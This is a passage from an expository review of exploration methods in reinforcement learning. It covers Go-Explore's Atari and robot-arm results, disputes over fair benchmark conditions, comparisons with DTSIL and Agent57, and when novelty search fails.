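The second reason means the gain is partly due to selection. The 24,758 figure is an average over 50 exploration runs, and the best of any ten runs will usually be above it. A policy could therefore beat that average without improving on its best demonstration.

Robustification lowered the score on three games, with the largest drop on Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588. Some of the Gravitar trajectories may have depended on luck that no policy could repeat. But luck may not be the main cause, because Salimans and Chen also had trouble with this game and suspected that the shrunken screen made it hard to see what was happening.

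### Lucky crossings on a busy highway

Ecoffet and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how saved states could produce a trajectory that no training can make reliable. A robot has to cross a busy highway. The traffic is different every time, and there is no safe way to walk across, but there is an overpass some distance away.

Suppose the highway has five lanes, and random actions get the robot across each lane once in ten attempts. If Go-Explore saves the simulator's state after each lane, the robot reaches the other side after 50 attempts on average. If it had to start again from the roadside each time, it would succeed only once in 100,000 attempts. Saving progress makes Go-Explore efficient, but it also hides how dangerous the route is.

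The replacement rule makes this problem worse. Even if the archive already contains a safe route to the other side over the overpass, the direct route replaces it because it is shorter and scores the same. Robustification then receives a demonstration of the robot walking through traffic, and those actions may not work when the traffic is different.

One remedy is to make the agent travel back to each cell under changing conditions, as the policy-based version of Go-Explore does. A robot that must cross every lane again on each attempt will rarely get through the traffic, so it is more likely to learn to use the overpass. Ecoffet and colleagues tested this version on Atari games with sticky actions, but not on a task with an unsafe shortcut like crossing the highway.

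They also proposed recording how often the policy succeeds in returning to each cell, and keeping the old route until the new one is reliable. They did not build this, because Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall didn't require it. Another of their untested ideas, for the version with saved states, was to repeat the exploration phase many times with different random events to find which routes work consistently. Two routes would count as the same if they passed through the same cells in the same order.

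Ecoffet and colleagues report that unrepeatable luck was not a major obstacle in their experiments, and the 198 successes with the robot arm support this. But sticky actions are a mild form of randomness, and a much easier test than traffic with unpredictable drivers would be. They disturb the agent's timing, but the walls, ladders and enemies still follow fixed rules.

### Returning with a policy

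Policy-based Go-Explore trains a *goal-conditioned policy*, a network that takes the current screen and a goal as input and learns to reach the goal. In each attempt, the algorithm selects a cell from the archive, and the policy tries to reach it from the start of the game.

In early tests, the policy did poorly when its goal was a distant cell, so Ecoffet and colleagues gave it the stored route one cell at a time. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each of these sub-goals and 3 for the last, on top of the game's own points, which they limited to between −2 and 2 per step. Reaching any of the nine cells after the current sub-goal also counts, so the agent can take a shortcut or recover from a small detour.

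Sub-goal rewards and the archive together deal with both causes of detachment. The reward for a sub-goal doesn't shrink with repeated visits, as a novelty bonus does, so the agent still has a reason to follow a familiar path. The archive keeps a record of that path even if the network has partly forgotten it.

The first success at a difficult obstacle usually comes from a lucky series of random actions, and the network can learn little from one success. Policy-based Go-Explore therefore also uses self-imitation. Of its 256 parallel training processes, 16 replay stored trajectories instead of playing.

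To avoid derailment, the algorithm adds randomness when the agent gets stuck. The network gives each action a score, which determines its probability. If the agent takes longer to reach the next sub-goal than the stored trajectory did, the algorithm divides all the scores by

1 + (0.01 × d)²

where d is the number of steps by which the agent is late. This brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose the policy chooses between two actions and gives one of them a 1% chance. When the agent is 100 steps late, that chance rises to 9%, and at 200 steps to about 29%. Once the agent reaches the sub-goal, the divisor returns to 1. Apart from a small entropy bonus throughout training, the agent explores on the way back only where it has stopped making progress.

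After the agent returns to a cell, it explores with random actions half the time. The other half, it uses the policy to pursue goals that the algorithm picks from the archive or from the cells next to the agent, including undiscovered ones. An agent that has learned to climb ladders can then use that skill in a new room, whereas an agent taking random actions would have to discover it again.

A virtual coin toss decided each time whether the agent explored with the policy or with random actions, so both methods started from similar situations. At first they found new cells at the same rate. By the end of training, the policy had found about four times as many as random actions had, on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. The agent also found new cells on the way back, about twice as many as it found with random actions after arriving.

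With sticky actions and cells based on domain knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. Both scores are far above the human average, which is about 6,460 on Pitfall, so Go-Explore doesn't need saved states to do well on these games.

Saved states still helped a great deal. With cells based on the same domain knowledge, the version that used saved states and then robustified its trajectories scored about 18 times as much as the policy-based version on Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much on Pitfall. The comparison isn't exact, because the policy-based scores were still rising when training stopped and each policy-based attempt ended at the first death. Ecoffet and colleagues ended attempts there to avoid a bug in the Atari software that prevents a player on its last life from reaching the next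 level of Montezuma's Revenge. They tested the policy-based version only with domain knowledge, so its performance with cells made from shrunken images is unknown.

### A similar method from another group

*Efficient Exploration with Self-Imitation Learning via Trajectory-Conditioned Policy* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a similar method, DTSIL (Diverse Trajectory-conditioned Self-Imitation Learning), while Ecoffet and colleagues were working on the policy-based version of Go-Explore. Like Go-Explore, it keeps the best trajectory to each kind of state and favours rarely visited ones. It trains a policy to follow these trajectories, and the agent then explores with random actions. Once DTSIL has found a trajectory with a high enough score, it switches to practising the best ones.

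Guo and colleagues compared DTSIL with an agent that received a bonus of 1/√n, where n came from the same visit counts that DTSIL used. In a small grid world, an agent had 35 steps to collect apples near the start or take a key, open a door and reach a more valuable treasure. DTSIL learned to earn the maximum of 8 points, while the bonus agent never reached the treasure. On Montezuma's Revenge, DTSIL with an added bonus discovered about 40 rooms on average, but the agent with only the bonus never got past the first level, which has 24 rooms. Because neither agent could load saved states, this comparison is better evidence that remembering and following routes helps than Go-Explore's robot arm experiment, in which only one of the methods could load them.

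After 3.2 billion frames, policy-based Go-Explore scored roughly 18,000 points more than DTSIL on Montezuma's Revenge and roughly 6,000 more on Pitfall. Ecoffet and colleagues suspect the difference comes from exploring with the policy and adding randomness when the agent is stuck, neither of which DTSIL does. But the methods also differ in how they present the route to the network and in many settings, and no experiment separated these factors.

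According to Ecoffet and colleagues, DTSIL played without sticky actions, which would have made its task easier. But the latest version of Guo and colleagues' paper reports that DTSIL did use them, and gives scores of 22,616 on Montezuma's Revenge and 12,446 on Pitfall. If so, Go-Explore still scored higher, but its test conditions were no harder than DTSIL's.

### Resets in later robotics research

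Robotics researchers still use saved simulator states where they can. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) divides door opening into stages and saves a snapshot of the simulation whenever the robot enters a stage, so that later attempts can start from there. A humanoid robot's policy reached every stage after about 1,700 rounds of training with the 100 most recent snapshots, compared with more than 4,000 rounds with ten.

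Without snapshots, training failed at the door handle. A robot that hadn't yet learned to grasp the handle kept bumping into the door, and each collision reduced its reward, so it learned to stay away. The same kind of deceptive reward keeps the disaster robot at its starting point. The snapshots left the reward unchanged but gave the robot enough practice at the handle to get past it. Because the policy itself trains from these snapshots, the method also doesn't need a separate phase to turn a fixed list of actions into a policy.

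Cago, introduced in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026), returns to a chosen state with a goal-conditioned policy, as policy-based Go-Explore does. It then explores with a second policy, trained to imitate a limited set of demonstrations. This keeps the agent close to behaviour known to be useful, while some randomness in its actions lets it try alternatives. Cago trains the goal-conditioned policy in a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions, so that the policy can learn more than the demonstrations contain. However, Cago still resets the environment to starting states taken from the demonstrations.

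Policy-based Go-Explore also relies on a simpler kind of reset, because every attempt starts at the beginning of the game. With a physical robot, someone or something has to put the robot and the objects back. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) tested the effect of removing such resets in a simulated task where a robot arm has to reach a target. The arm either returned to its starting position every 50 steps or carried on from wherever it was. Over a million steps, the arm without resets visited a much narrower range of positions. It learned with a standard algorithm that has no archive, so the experiment doesn't show how Go-Explore would do. An archive could give such an arm distant positions to aim for, but the arm would need a policy that can reach them from anywhere, and Go-Explore's stored routes all begin at the same starting point.

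## How well does Go-Explore do on hard-exploration benchmarks, and are the comparisons fair?

Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore mainly on Atari games, especially Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and on a simulated robot arm. It scored far above earlier algorithms on most of these tasks. But it could load saved game states during training, which the earlier algorithms did not do. Its highest scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall also relied on hand-made cells.

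### Two games that defeated earlier agents

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides the explorer Panama Joe through tombs full of traps and enemies. Joe has to complete many intermediate steps, such as collecting items to unlock rooms, before he earns a reward (The Register, 2018). Ordinary reinforcement learning agents usually failed to leave the first room. The game has three different levels, and every later level is almost a copy of the third, so an agent that can reliably finish the third can keep playing until time runs out.

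In Pitfall, the player has 20 minutes to collect treasure in a jungle, according to *TextAtari* (2025). The player must swing over water on ropes and jump over crocodiles and rolling barrels. There are only 32 treasures in 255 rooms, many of which look identical, and players lose a few points for many mistakes, so standard algorithms learn to stand still.

### The dispute over randomness

Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, announced that Go-Explore averaged 35,410 points on Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge and 469,209 with it. The best earlier average was 11,347, and human experts averaged 34,900. Some of the networks passed 2 million points, above the human record of 1,219,200. On Pitfall, Go-Explore averaged over 21,000 with domain knowledge. Lehman and colleagues knew of no earlier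 algorithm that had scored above zero on that game without human demonstrations.

MIT Technology Review's *Uber has cracked two classic ’80s video games* (2018) presented the result as a success but noted that not everyone was enthusiastic, including Alex Irpan, a machine-learning software engineer. Other researchers objected to how the announcement compared Go-Explore with its competitors. Because Atari games are predictable, an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. The usual safeguard was to begin each test with a random number of *no-ops*, up to 30 steps in which the agent does nothing. This produces only about 30 different openings, after which the game is as predictable as before.

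Sticky actions, which Marlos Machado and colleagues had proposed in 2017, disturb the agent's timing throughout the game. Burda and colleagues had used them for random network distillation, the main competitor on Montezuma's Revenge, while Go-Explore had faced only no-ops. Lehman and colleagues replied that no-ops had been the convention since at least 2015 and that they hadn't known researchers were moving away from it. They then tested their existing networks with sticky actions, and later trained new ones to cope with them:

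| Average score | Trained and tested with no-ops | Same networks, tested with sticky actions | New networks, trained and tested with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, no domain knowledge | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
| Pitfall, domain knowledge | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

As critics had argued, the choice of test mattered. Sticky actions cut the original networks' scores by between 45% and 85%. The reduced scores still beat the previous best, and training with sticky actions recovered most of the loss in two of the three cases. One of the new Pitfall networks scored 64,616 points after learning from a demonstration that scored 22,505, so it had evidently learned more than a fixed sequence of moves.

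The critics also objected that Go-Explore had faced no randomness during exploration. Lehman and colleagues answered that whether this matters depends on what the benchmark is meant to represent. If a simulator is available, as it often is in robotics, only the final policy has to cope with randomness, so there is no reason to make the search harder by adding it. An agent that has to learn directly in the real world faces randomness from the start. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two situations and conceded that random network distillation still held the record when randomness was present throughout training.

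This is a good defence of the method, but it narrows the original claim. The announcement compared an algorithm that needs a predictable, resettable game with algorithms that don't, and called the game "solved" without specifying which problem had been solved. Policy-based Go-Explore later did well with sticky actions throughout training, but only with hand-made cells.

### Scores under the stricter test

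In the 2019 paper, Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge and over 650,000 with it. On Pitfall, it scored almost 60,000 with domain knowledge. Without it, the exploration phase found no treasure, so robustification had no useful demonstration to work from.

For the 2021 version, Ecoffet and colleagues tuned the cells automatically and tested every final policy with both sticky actions and no-ops. They picked the best-performing version of each network and then tested it again on 1,000 new games, so that a lucky first test would not inflate the result. These are the scores without domain knowledge on nine of the 11 games:

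| Game | Average human | Previous best | Exploration phase | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Centipede | 12,017 | 10,166 | 613,815 | 1,422,628 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Skiing | −4,336 | −10,386 | −4,242 | −3,660 |
| Freeway | 30 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
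| Solaris | 12,326 | 3,282 | 20,306 | 19,671 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

The final policies scored above the average human on all 11 games and beat the previous best on every game except Freeway, where both reached the maximum score. Their scores ranged from 140 times the previous best on Centipede to 19% above it on Venture. On Pitfall, the policy scored only 8% above the average human and collected about 6% of the 112,000 points available.

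The average human score is also fairly easy to beat. On Montezuma's Revenge, experts score about seven times as much. Go-Explore's score of 43,791 is above the expert average too, but far below the human record.

With domain knowledge, the final policies averaged 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge, which beats the record, and 102,571 on Pitfall, close to the maximum. The score on Montezuma's Revenge was limited mainly by the testing software, which ends each game after 400,000 frames, a little under two hours of play. When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the limit, one agent often passed 40 million points in 58 hours of game time. They also had to fix a bug that had gone unnoticed because no earlier agent had scored high enough. The game's score counter returns to zero after a million points, and the software treated this as a loss of a million.

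Ecoffet and colleagues also ran the exploration phase alone on the other 44 games in their collection. In all 55 games, it found at least one trajectory that scored above the average human, and in 46 it beat the best published policy. This second comparison is much weaker than the one in the table, because the exploration score is the best game found in a whole run in a deterministic environment, while the published policies were scored on their average with sticky actions. On Private Eye, the exploration phase passed the average human by less than 1%, and it needed 15 billion frames to do so instead of the usual 2 billion.

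### The robot arm

The robot task tests whether the method works outside video games. A simulated robot arm must pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of which are behind latched doors. It earns a reward only when the object is on the correct shelf. Robotics researchers often make grasping easier by restricting the arm to positions from which a grasp is likely, but Ecoffet and colleagues let the program control all nine joints over their full range.

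Without any special exploration method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, never earned a reward in 20 runs of a billion frames each. The agent with a count-based bonus on Go-Explore's cells never earned one either, in 40 runs of 2 billion frames each.

Go-Explore's exploration phase found a way to put the object on the target shelf in all 200 runs, 50 for each shelf, using 20 million frames per run. Robustification then produced a reliable policy in 99% of cases. A policy counted as reliable if its success rate stayed above 98.5% for nearly 20 million frames. During training, an attempt continued for up to 54 steps after the object reached the shelf, and the policy lost a point if it took the object out again, so a throw that bounced back out was not enough.

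Finding a solution took far fewer frames than making it reliable. The successful robustification runs took up to 2 billion frames, as much as 100 times the number allotted to exploration, and the two failed runs were still unreliable after more than 3 billion. The experiment was also run only in simulation. The hand-made cells used exact information from the simulator, such as whether both fingers of the gripper touched the object, which a real robot would have to work out from cameras or other sensors.

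### Touching, grasping and lifting

Ecoffet and colleagues could look for derailment in the bonus agent's failure. To put an object on a shelf, the arm has to touch it, close both fingers around it, and then lift it. If the agent had never discovered grasping, it would have had an ordinary exploration problem, but if it grasped the object occasionally and couldn't do so again, that would fit derailment.

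They checked how often 20 of the bonus runs had reached each step:

- All 20 runs discovered both touching and grasping.
- In 18 runs, the count for grasping was at least ten times lower than the count for touching.
- In one of the other two runs, the agent grasped more often but never lifted the object.
- In the last run, the agent did lift the object, but the count for lifting was more than ten times lower than the count for grasping.

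The bonus should have drawn the agent back to grasping. Under the 1/√n rule, a cell with a tenth of the visits gives about three times the bonus, and the cells that involved grasping often had some of the lowest counts. But the agent rarely managed to return to this valuable stepping stone after discovering it.

This is good evidence that failure to return was the bottleneck, but it is less conclusive about why the agent failed to return. Random actions may have spoiled the grasp, as the derailment hypothesis predicts, or the network may have had too few successful grasps to learn from, in which case it would have failed even without random actions. Ecoffet and colleagues could have separated these explanations by varying the randomness in the agent's actions, but report no such test.

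### How much did saved states help?

Salimans and Chen wrote that starting attempts from states in a human demonstration largely bypasses the exploration problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore still has to solve this hard problem in its exploration phase, because it must find its own demonstration.

Earlier attempts suggest that saving and reloading the game isn't enough without a good way to decide which saved states to keep. Some critics had replied that any program with this ability would get through the game by exhaustive search. Planning programs had searched Atari games from saved states for years, but the best score by a general-purpose one on Montezuma's Revenge was 540 points, achieved by Nir Lipovetzky, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner in 2015. In 2016, a student added a few rules written for the game, such as not exploring the same position twice, and reached 14,900. Go-Explore's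 exploration phase averaged 24,758 without any such rules.

The scores are still hard to compare with those of ordinary agents. The "previous best" in the table is the highest score among 23 algorithms and variants that always had to play from the start of the game. Ecoffet and colleagues included only work tested with sticky actions, which is reasonable because sticky actions can lower scores a great deal. But this rule is also why the previous best on Pitfall is zero, even though an earlier agent had made progress on the game. Never Give Up had averaged 8,400 there without sticky actions, more than Go-Explore scored with sticky actions and no domain knowledge.

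### How much did knowledge of the game help?

Hand-made cells raised Go-Explore's final score about 40-fold on Montezuma's Revenge, from 43,791 to 1.7 million, and about 15-fold on Pitfall, from 6,954 to 102,571. The cells contain only a few facts about the game, and the final network still plays from the screen alone. But those facts identify which differences between states matter, and working that out is a large part of the difficulty. The higher scores depend on a good description of the task, so the lower scores are the right ones to compare with agents that learned from the screen without such help.

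Even the shrunken images suit some games better than others. In Montezuma's Revenge, most changes in brightness come from the character moving, so a coarse image roughly records the character's position. Huizinga acknowledged after the announcement that the method would probably do poorly in three-dimensional games, where turning the camera changes the whole screen. The automatic tuning made the images useful in more Atari games, but Ecoffet and colleagues did not test them in a three-dimensional game.

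The robot experiment is fairer in this respect, because the bonus agent used the same cells as Go-Explore. A good description of the task was evidently not enough to make an ordinary bonus work.

### The cost in frames

A final policy for Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge needs ten demonstrations, each from an exploration run of 2 billion frames, and another 10 billion frames of robustification, for a total of 30 billion frames. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so this is about 16 years of continuous play. Solaris took 10 billion more frames, which brings its total to about 21 years.

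Domain knowledge made exploration more effective and reduced the number of frames it needed. With exploration runs of 1 billion frames, the total for Montezuma's Revenge falls to 20 billion frames, or about 10.5 years of game time.

These totals leave out the frames the agent skipped by loading saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this is the right way to count, because anyone who used Go-Explore in practice would skip them too. That is true of computing time on a simulator, but the totals greatly understate the experience an agent would need if it had to travel back to each cell, as a robot in the real world would.

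Go-Explore trained on about 30 billion frames and Burda and colleagues' agents on about 2 billion, so some of Go-Explore's lead could come from its larger budget. The budget probably isn't the main reason, because when Ali Taïga and colleagues extended the training of several bonus methods to a billion frames, scores on the hard games mostly stopped improving. But nobody in these comparisons trained a bonus method on 30 billion frames under the same conditions.

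### Agent57

*Agent57* (2020), which appeared while Ecoffet and colleagues were finishing their work, extended Never Give Up and passed the average human on all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. Never Give Up's policies each put a different weight on the novelty bonus, and Agent57 added a mechanism that learns which policy scores highest in each game. It didn't load saved states or use hand-made cells, but it trained for even longer, about 100 billion frames, or 53 years of play.

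Ecoffet and colleagues compared its scores with those of Go-Explore without domain knowledge. Go-Explore was ahead on seven of the 11 games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 43,791 against 9,352. Agent57 was ahead on the other four:

| Game | Go-Explore | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 18,756 |
| Gravitar | 7,588 | 19,214 |
| Solaris | 19,671 | 44,200 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 2,628 |

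Agent57 played without sticky actions, which made its test easier. Go-Explore still won seven games, and the easier test may explain some of Agent57's four wins. But Go-Explore could load saved states during training. We can't calculate how far these two advantages offset each other, so we can't tell from the scores which method explores better. The scores do show that an agent can beat the average human on Pitfall with novelty bonuses alone, without an archive of routes, if it has enough training and the game is predictable.

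*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) later built on this approach with MEME, an agent that reached human level with about a two-hundredth of the frames Agent57 had needed. On Alien, for example, Agent57 had scored 3,094 after a billion frames, while MEME scored 83,683. Agent57 did eventually surpass MEME's score on that game, reaching 252,890 after 90 billion frames.

### Later tests and their rules

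Researchers still test exploration on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and still disagree about what a program may do during training. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GowU, a tree search guided by uncertainty that, like Go-Explore, explores first and trains a policy afterwards. On Pitfall, GowU switches off the game's 20-minute limit during exploration by writing a new time into the emulator's memory at every step. The limit applies again when the policy is trained and tested.

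This goes further than loading a saved state, because it lets the search do things that are impossible in the real game. Go-Explore's defenders could again argue that only the final policy has to obey the rules, but a route that takes 40 minutes to reach a treasure is of little use to a policy that has only 20 minutes.

Carlson used different rules for different methods in the same set of experiments. The archive methods, including a new implementation of Go-Explore, played Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall without sticky actions and read their hand-made cells directly from the emulator's memory. The agents with novelty bonuses learned from the screen and played with sticky actions. The comparison between TopoExplore and Go-Explore is fair, since both had the same advantages, but comparing either with the bonus agents repeats the problem that critics raised in 2018.

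*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) follows much stricter rules. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns its own *options*, which are reusable skills that last for several steps. It plays ten hard games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, with sticky actions and no information about how many lives it has left. It uses the same settings for every game and trains on 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of play and 1/150 of Go-Explore's total. Wayfarer is compared with Rainbow, among other agents. Ali Taïga and colleagues also trained Rainbow for 200 million frames with sticky actions, so researchers can compare discovered options with novelty bonuses on nearly equal terms.

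## When does seeking novelty alone fail to find rewarding behaviour?

In Lehman and Stanley's closed mazes, a robot soon ran out of easy ways to do something new, and the remaining ways required the driving skills it needed to reach the goal. Seeking novelty works much less well when easy novelty never runs out. It can also fail because the description of behaviour leaves out important differences, because very few of the agent's possible behaviours reach the goal, or because the archive loses records of past behaviour.

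### Open space around the maze

Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's walls, so a robot could leave and drive around in the empty area outside. Novelty search had solved the closed maze in 39 of 40 runs but solved the open one in only 5 of 100. Fitness-based search solved the open maze in 2 of 100 runs, which is not a statistically significant difference.

In the open maze, a robot can earn a high novelty score by leaving through the gap and heading in a slightly different direction from earlier robots. The search then breeds from the networks that control these robots, even though they have learned nothing about driving through a maze.

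The extra space also leaves fewer attempts for the maze itself. If the robots could cover a square ten times as wide as the maze, the maze would take up only 1% of it, so 99% of evenly spread attempts would fall outside the maze.

Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, studied exploration of an unbounded plane with no goal. Their program picked a point from an archive at random, changed its coordinates slightly and kept the new point if it was more than 0.5 away from all the others. The archive grew more and more slowly, because most of the points the program picked were deep inside the area it had already covered. Picking only from recent additions made the archive grow faster, but taking this too far left gaps in the middle and made the whole search drift.

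Novelty search similarly favours the edge of the explored area, because it breeds from the behaviours with the most distant neighbours. In the open maze, this probably draws the search outwards, even though the goal is inside.

Lehman and Stanley expect similar trouble in pattern classification, where a program sorts things such as photographs into categories. Nothing like a wall or the laws of physics limits the program's answers, so it can sort 100 photographs into two categories in about 10³⁰ ways, almost all of them new but useless.

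Rewarding closeness to the goal failed almost every time in the open maze, so the results there don't support using it instead of novelty search. An experimenter could keep novelty search but give no novelty score to robots that leave the maze. Lehman and Stanley later proposed minimum requirements of this kind, but the experimenter has to know which behaviours are safe to rule out.

### Descriptions that merge the wrong behaviours

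Every useful description treats some different behaviours as the same. Two experiments by Lehman and Stanley on the closed hard maze show when this does harm.

In one experiment, they laid a grid over the maze and recorded only the square where the robot stopped. They tried 24 grids, the coarsest with two squares on each side, and ran novelty search 40 times with each. Only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 attempts. The worst grid, with four squares on each side, needed 117,107 attempts on average, about three times as many as when they recorded the robot's exact position.

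In the other experiment, only the robot's distance to the goal was recorded, and novelty search solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Distance distinguishes far more than the 16 behaviours of the four-by-four grid, but it treats places in unrelated parts of the maze as the same if they are equally far from the goal. Once many robots have reached a dead end, a stepping stone at the same distance from the goal no longer counts as new. The grid merges only places that are close together, so a distant part of the maze still counts as new.

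Steijn Kistemaker and Shimon Whiteson proposed a more general rule in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*. A description can safely merge two networks if their descendants are about equally likely to reach any given fitness. They tested this on a toy problem in which they could calculate those chances. A point starts in one corner of a 100-by-100 grid and has to reach the opposite corner. Each mutation moves it by up to three cells in each direction. They ran each version 70 times, with up to two million attempts per run.

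| Description of the point's position | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact cell | 63,440 attempts on average |
| Grid folded along the diagonal from start to goal | 27,427 attempts on average |
| Grid folded along the other diagonal | Only 6 of 70 runs succeeded |

Folding the grid along the first diagonal merges each cell with its mirror image, which is equally far from the goal. This speeds up the search, because exploring both cells would waste time. Folding along the other diagonal gives the goal the same description as the starting corner, where the whole population begins. Both folds leave the same number of possible descriptions, so the difference in their effects must come from which cells they merge.

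Kistemaker and Whiteson also tested how coarse a description can be by grouping neighbouring cells into larger blocks and varying the size of the mutations. With mutations of up to three cells, blocks two cells wide did no harm, but blocks five cells wide slowed the search considerably. With mutations of up to 12 cells, even blocks ten cells wide did no harm. Everything inside a block counts as the same behaviour, so the search wanders at random there until a mutation crosses the edge. Lehman and Stanley's coarse grids may have worked for the same reason, if a single mutation was often enough to send a robot into another part of the maze.

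A description can also leave out everything relevant to the task. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, give the example of a maze robot described by the direction it faces at the end of a run. The robot could produce every possible description by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze.

Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good description may be as hard as solving the original problem. The experimenter needs to know which features of behaviour affect success, but doesn't need to know how they affect it. Writing a good reward requires more knowledge than this. Their rule can help explain why a description failed, but it is little help in choosing one, because calculating the descendants' chances would require already knowing where the solutions are. Other researchers have tried having a model learn the description instead.

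### Too many dimensions

A longer description distinguishes more behaviours, but the number of possible behaviours grows very quickly with its length. Suppose an experimenter divides the possible values of each number in a description into 20 ranges, and calls each combination of ranges a cell. A description with two numbers has 20², or 400, cells, and one with six has 20⁶, or 64 million. A run of 250,000 attempts could visit every cell of the first description hundreds of times, but at most 0.4% of the cells of the second.

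Bowman and Grindrod measured how thinly an archive covers such spaces. Their archived points were always more than 0.5 apart, so they could draw a ball with a radius of 0.25 around each one without any overlap. They then estimated the share of the space that the balls filled:

| Dimensions | Share filled | Largest share possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 91% |
| 3 | 21% | 74% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 37% |

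In two dimensions, the archive filled almost half as much space as the best possible arrangement. In six dimensions, it filled only about 1/75 as much as the best arrangement, leaving many gaps where a goal could be.

Distances also become less informative when there are many dimensions. *BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021) points out that a point's nearest and farthest neighbours are then often almost equally far away. Two random points in a square with sides of length 1 are about 0.52 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a 400-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, the average distance is about 8.2, but the standard deviation is still about 0.24. A novelty score based on such distances would be nearly the same for every behaviour.

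Lehman and Stanley described each attempt with 400 dimensions by recording the robot's two coordinates 200 times. Novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently, with no significant loss of performance.

The calculations above assume that every number in the description can vary independently. But a robot is always close to where it was two time steps earlier, and the walls limit where it can go next. Most lists of 400 numbers would describe a robot jumping back and forth across the maze, which no network can make it do. The size of the search therefore depends on how many different behaviours the agent can produce, rather than how many the description could record.

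Lehman and Stanley also partly credit NEAT's growth from small networks to large ones, which delays the most chaotic routes. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest another explanation, that the positions along a route were so closely related that recording more of them added little. They compared a description based on the end position with one based on eight positions along the route, using 70 runs of each in three mazes.

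In the hard maze, the eight positions were highly correlated, and using all of them worked about as well as using the end position alone. In the medium maze, the correlation was lower, and the end position alone worked better. Both results fit Kistemaker and Whiteson's explanation. But in a third maze, the star maze, the correlation was only slightly higher than in the medium maze, and using all eight positions worked much better. Many robots got stuck in narrow corridors and ended up in almost the same place, so the route may have been a better guide to what their descendants could do. Kistemaker and Whiteson call the star maze result puzzling and leave it unresolved.

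Extra dimensions are most harmful when they vary freely and have nothing to do with the goal. In another version of the toy grid, each candidate had four points that mutated independently, but only the first had to reach the goal. When the description included two of the irrelevant points, 21 of 70 runs failed to reach the goal within two million attempts. With all three, 29 failed. The search used its attempts on new arrangements of the irrelevant points.

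*Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) identifies the same problem in robotics. It cites Cuccu and Gomez's *When Novelty is Not Enough* (2011), among other work, for the finding that novelty search can perform poorly if the behaviour space is vast or includes dimensions unrelated to the task. The 2014 paper addresses this by adding a reward for performance.

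### A small target

Even with a good description of behaviour, novelty search may fail if the goal occupies a very small part of the behaviour space. In *Novelty Search: A Theoretical Perspective*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like a program that picks behaviours uniformly at random from that space. They found this model consistent with a standard novelty search experiment.

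Novelty search could plausibly cover a maze evenly, because thinly covered areas give higher novelty scores, which draw the search there until those areas are as crowded as the rest. Even coverage is hard to achieve when the algorithm can change only the networks. Most random networks might drive a robot straight into the nearest wall, so picking networks at random would cover the maze very unevenly.

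If the model is right, we can estimate how long the search will take. Suppose the goal fills a fraction p of the behaviour space. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, so the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, and the chance of having missed the goal after n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a goal fills a thousandth of the space, the search needs 1,000 attempts on average to find it, and has a 5% chance of still missing it after 3,000. If success requires each number in the description to be in one particular range out of 20, the search needs 400 attempts on average with two numbers and 64 million with six. About one in 256 runs of 250,000 attempts would find the six-number goal.

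With a good reward, a program could find the goal in far fewer attempts. If the reward showed separately whether each of the six numbers was right, the program could adjust them one at a time and would need at most 120 attempts. Doncieux and colleagues argue that without such a clue, the best strategy is to cover the space as evenly as possible, because the goal could be anywhere. Bowman and Grindrod object that a search with an archive ought to do better than random sampling. In this calculation the possible gain is small, since a search that never visited the same cell twice would only halve the average number of attempts.

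The formula assumes that the behaviour space has limits, because nothing can spread evenly over an infinite area. It also applies only after the search has spread out. Early on, most robots stop near the start, and on a hard task the search may need most of its attempts just to reach distant areas. The estimate of 1/p is therefore probably too optimistic for a goal that is hard to reach.

Wiegand, in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, finds that simplified versions of novelty search converge to an *ε-net*, an archive in which every possible behaviour is within a distance ε of some archived one and no two archived behaviours are closer together than ε. A goal region smaller than ε can fit between archived behaviours, so the archive may not contain a solution even though it covers the whole space.

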